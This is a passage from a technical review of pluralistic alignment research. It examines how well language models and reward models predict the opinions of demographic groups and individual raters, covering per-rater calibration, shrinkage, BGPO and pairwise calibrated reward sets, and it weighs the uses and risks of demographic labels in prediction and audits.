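The 13.8% applies only to low-resource countries in GlobalOpinionQA, a set of international survey questions. The table compares the lightest and heaviest thirds of groups in every country category, including results for a subset of questions about health and the environment. The error is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical.

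| Questions | Countries | Error, lightest third | Error, heaviest third | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | High-resource | 0.1300 | 0.1323 | 1.8% |
| All topics | Medium-resource | 0.1329 | 0.1369 | 3.0% |
| All topics | Low-resource | 0.1138 | 0.1295 | 13.8% |
| Health and environment | High-resource | 0.0965 | 0.1131 | 17.2% |
| Health and environment | Medium-resource | 0.0922 | 0.1111 | 20.5% |
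| Health and environment | Low-resource | 0.1063 | 0.1216 | 14.4% |

These relationships are weak. Across all topics in low-resource countries, the rank correlation between weight and error was 0.059. This correlation is highly significant only because the analysis includes over 120,000 group-question pairs.

The choice of target is a more serious problem. Wu and colleagues compared each group's predicted answers with the answers of the whole country. If a country splits 60/40 on a question and a small religious group splits 20/80, a perfect prediction for that group would count as a large error, while a prediction close to the national average would count as a success. Small groups could therefore have low measured error because the language model has little information about them and predicts something near the average. A group's weight also estimates its share of the population, not its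 share of any training data.

In a separate analysis, Wu and colleagues compared predictions with groups' own answers, using survey records that covered 79% of the groups. Writing several opinions for each group instead of one cut the average error from 0.381 to 0.267. This supports the idea that disagreement within groups matters, since a single typical opinion represents most groups poorly. Wu and colleagues didn't break this error down by group weight, which would have been the proper way to test whether small groups are predicted less accurately.

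### A slope and offset for every rater

Raj studied individual raters instead of groups, in a workshop paper that corrects a reward model for how each PRISM participant uses the scoring scale. The correction is

score = slope × reward + offset

The slope is the number of points a participant adds for each extra unit of reward, and the offset is the score they give when the reward is zero. A generous participant has a high offset, and one who uses the whole scale tends to have a steep slope.

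Some participants supplied only six scores, too few for a reliable fit. Raj therefore uses partial pooling, also called shrinkage, to move each person's slope and offset towards the average.

When all 1,394 raters shared one slope and one offset, the root mean squared error on held-out scores was 25.52 points out of 100. Fitting each rater separately reduced it to 23.73, and shrinkage reduced it to 23.33, 8.58% below the shared fit. In a stricter test that held out whole conversations, the improvement was 5.88%, compared with 8.13% for a method that clusters raters by learned patterns in their preferences.

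Most of the gain came from knowing how generously each person rated. Adjusting only the offsets gave a 7.46% improvement, while adjusting only the slopes gave 0.74%. The offset correction worked even when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information about the responses.

The correction doesn't change which of two responses the model scores higher, because multiplying rewards by a positive slope and adding a constant keeps them in the same order. Accuracy on pairs therefore stayed at 68.3%. The average log loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%, but the median change was close to zero. Raj attributes the improvement to a minority of raters with unusual offsets. That is hard to reconcile with the formula, because subtracting a rater's score for one response from their score for another cancels the offset.

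Raj then tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency predict the slopes and offsets. After correction for multiple tests, only the link between gender and the offset remained, and gender explained 1.8% of the variance in offsets. The estimated standard deviation of offsets between raters is about 11 points, so for two groups of equal size, 1.8% of the variance would correspond to a difference in average offset of about 3 points.

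This is good evidence that the recorded attributes say little about how people use a scoring scale. It doesn't test whether calibration error differs between groups, for three reasons:

- The offset has no effect on a choice between two responses, so a group can have an unusual offset and perfectly calibrated choice probabilities.
- A rater's slope averages over every topic. A reward model could be badly wrong about a group's preferences on religion and right about everything else, and the group's slopes might look ordinary.
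- Explained variance gives little weight to small groups. If 2% of raters scored everything 10 points lower than everyone else, their group would explain only about 1.7% of the variance in offsets. A large error for a small group can therefore look as minor as a 3-point difference between men and women.

### What shrinkage costs

Shrinkage made predictions worse than the shared fit for 392 raters (28.1%). Raj warns that it treats rare, extreme raters as more typical than they are, and that people with few scores may come disproportionately from underrepresented groups. He recommends checking minority raters separately. The average improvement held across subsets of the data, including demographic groups, but predictions can improve on average while getting worse for a large minority of raters.

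A calculation with Raj's variance estimates suggests that the 28.1% are not the unusual raters, at least for the offset. For someone with six scores, the partial-pooling formula gives a weight of about 0.56 to their own data and 0.44 to the average. If this person's true offset is 30 points below average, the shared fit predicts scores 30 points too high, and the shrunken fit predicts scores about 13 points too high. Shrinkage helps this rater a lot, but it leaves an error that a fit based only on their own scores would avoid on average.

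Which method is best depends on how unusual the person is:

| True offset of a rater with six scores | Method with the lowest expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Within about 6 points of the average | The shared fit |
| About 6 to 18 points from the average | Shrinkage |
| More than about 18 points from the average | The rater's own fit |

Many of the 392 raters may therefore have been ordinary people whose few scores were misleading by chance. The unusual raters are predicted less accurately than they would be by a method that gives more weight to their own scores. If offsets follow a bell curve, about one rater in ten is more than 18 points from the average.

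### Disagreement that a label can't explain

If demographic labels capture only some of the differences between people, it would help to know how much. Li, Song and colleagues, who used the Van Gogh example, divide disagreement into a part between labels and a part within them. For one question, let Y be a person's choice, B the belief behind it and G the person's group label. Then

I(Y; B) = I(Y; G) + I(Y; B | G)

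I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The left side is what a pooled prediction loses by ignoring beliefs. The first term on the right is the part that group labels recover, and the second is the disagreement left among people with the same label. The equation assumes that once a person's belief is known, the label adds no information.

For the divided viewers of the Van Gogh scene, knowing a viewer's belief provides one bit of information about each choice. If 80% of one group and 20% of another equally large group find the painting peaceful, the groups differ by 60 percentage points, but the group label provides only 0.28 bits. The remaining 0.72 bits of uncertainty come from disagreement within the groups. If the shares are 55% and 45%, the label provides less than 0.01 bits.

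Their training method, Belief-Grouped Policy Optimization (BGPO), is designed to identify the beliefs behind people's choices. For each question, a language model lists up to four beliefs, estimates how common each one is and who tends to hold it, and predicts what its holders would choose. Bayes' rule then divides credit for each observed choice among the beliefs that could have produced it. If 90% of people hold a belief that leads to a choice 20% of the time, and 10% hold one that leads to it 90% of the time, the rarer belief gets a third of the credit. After training, the model needs only the question as input.

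The next table gives the worst-predicted group's error, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, on five datasets. All figures are for models trained from Qwen3.5-4B.

| Dataset | Group label | Trained without labels | Trained with labels | BGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Political party | 0.053 | 0.049 | 0.028 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Country | 0.076 | 0.067 | 0.052 |
| DICES | Demographic group | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.078 |
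| ArtELingo, emotions about paintings | Language | 0.368 | 0.369 | 0.329 |
| PARA, ratings of photographs | Photographic experience | 0.567 | 0.564 | 0.478 |

In the first two columns of results, which use ordinary fine-tuning, adding labels helped the worst group a little on the two survey datasets, made almost no difference on the two image datasets and made its results considerably worse on DICES. BGPO had the lowest error on all five datasets, but it didn't make the groups much more equal. On DICES, the worst group's error was 1.9 times the average across groups with BGPO and 1.7 times with ordinary fine-tuning.

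BGPO also had advantages in this comparison, such as generating about 13,600 tokens per question at each training step, while the methods that sample eight responses generated about 4,100. Li, Song and colleagues kept only datasets whose labels carry information about people's choices, so the results apply only to such labels. Few people per language judged each ArtELingo painting, which adds noise to that dataset's group errors. The models tested predict answer distributions and are not reward models, and the study included no test of any estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

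An artificial task shows the effect of size more clearly. Simulated raters looked at a scene and picked an object by one of four rules, such as always choosing the red one. 10% of the raters followed the rarest rule, and each rater's label matched their rule 70% of the time. For followers of the rarest rule, the error was 0.361 with ordinary training on labels and 0.018 with BGPO, so their small share didn't make them unpredictable. Their labels were mixed with those of raters following other rules, and a method designed to find the rules could separate them.

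To find the rare rule, BGPO needed a step in which the model proposes beliefs after seeing a few real choices. Without that step, the error rose to 0.116. Each sample of real choices contains only four, so a belief held by 10% of people appears in 34% of samples (1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34), and a belief held by 1% would appear in about 4%.

Written beliefs can also be wrong. For one painting of a ruined city, BGPO assigned a 37% share to a belief that leads people to feel sadness, which no rater chose. It also predicted that 41% of Arabic-language raters would feel awe, but 80% did.

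### Whether to use demographic groups at all

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* argues against building reward models around predefined groups. Preferences depend on context, so a group may not have one set of preferences that holds for both travel advice and politics. Demographic traits explain only part of the variation between people. If a developer divides people finely enough to capture more of that variation, each group may have too little data to train on.

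Its alternative is a set of reward functions that reproduces how raters split on each pair, and a fairly small set is enough. If a developer could copy the preferences of 25 randomly chosen people, the expected squared error in the predicted split would be at most 1/(4 × 25) = 0.01, which is a root-mean-square error of 10 percentage points.

Such a set can easily miss a small group. If a group makes up 2% of the population, there is a 60% chance that none of the 25 people belongs to it. The paper also proves that a developer can remove reward functions that disagree with the population unusually often, in order to exclude views that most people would strongly reject, and that doing so reduces calibration only slightly. But a minority with consistent and harmless preferences can also disagree that often. Removing functions with a combined weight of 2% changes the predicted share on any pair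 by at most 2 percentage points, so the loss would barely show in the average error.

The paper also acknowledges that the shares alone can't show which raters made each choice. Suppose raters split 80/20 on each of ten pairs. The same fifth of them might be in the minority every time, or every rater might be in the minority on two of the ten. A model that always follows the majority would mispredict the same fifth on every pair in the first case, and every rater on two pairs in the second. Only data that links choices to raters can distinguish the two cases.

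Linking choices to individuals doesn't require demographic labels, but these labels have the practical advantage of existing before anyone collects a rating. A researcher can compare a dataset with a census and find that the dataset contains almost no older Indian women. No such check is possible for beliefs or clusters that a model discovers in the data, because a view that nobody in the data expressed can't form a cluster. Demographic categories also make it easier to hold developers to account. A regulator or an advocacy group can ask how well a system works for Muslims or for people over 65 and check the same groups on another developer's system, whereas a discovered cluster may have no equivalent there.

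Labels are also useful when a system knows nothing about an individual. Raj found that shrinkage did worse than the shared fit when a rater had given about three scores, and began to beat it at five. A new chatbot user has given none, so their group may be the only evidence available about their preferences, even though it is weak evidence.

Using that evidence to predict a person's preferences risks stereotyping them. If 80% of a group hold a belief, a model that treats every member as holding it is wrong about the other 20%. Wu and colleagues warn that conditioning on demographics can reproduce stereotypes, and that a language model asked to discard implausible combinations of traits may discard real minorities. They say developers shouldn't use demographic attributes to target individuals or to justify decisions about protected groups.

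Most of these objections concern prediction. A researcher can train a pooled model or a set of reward functions without demographic labels and still use the labels afterwards to measure errors. A model that never receives the labels can't use them to stereotype anyone. Weak prediction is also a smaller problem in an audit, because a label that predicts little about most individuals can still reveal a large average error for a few of them. But an audit by demographic group will miss people whose views are unusual within their group, and it requires raters to disclose sensitive facts such as religion and ethnicity.
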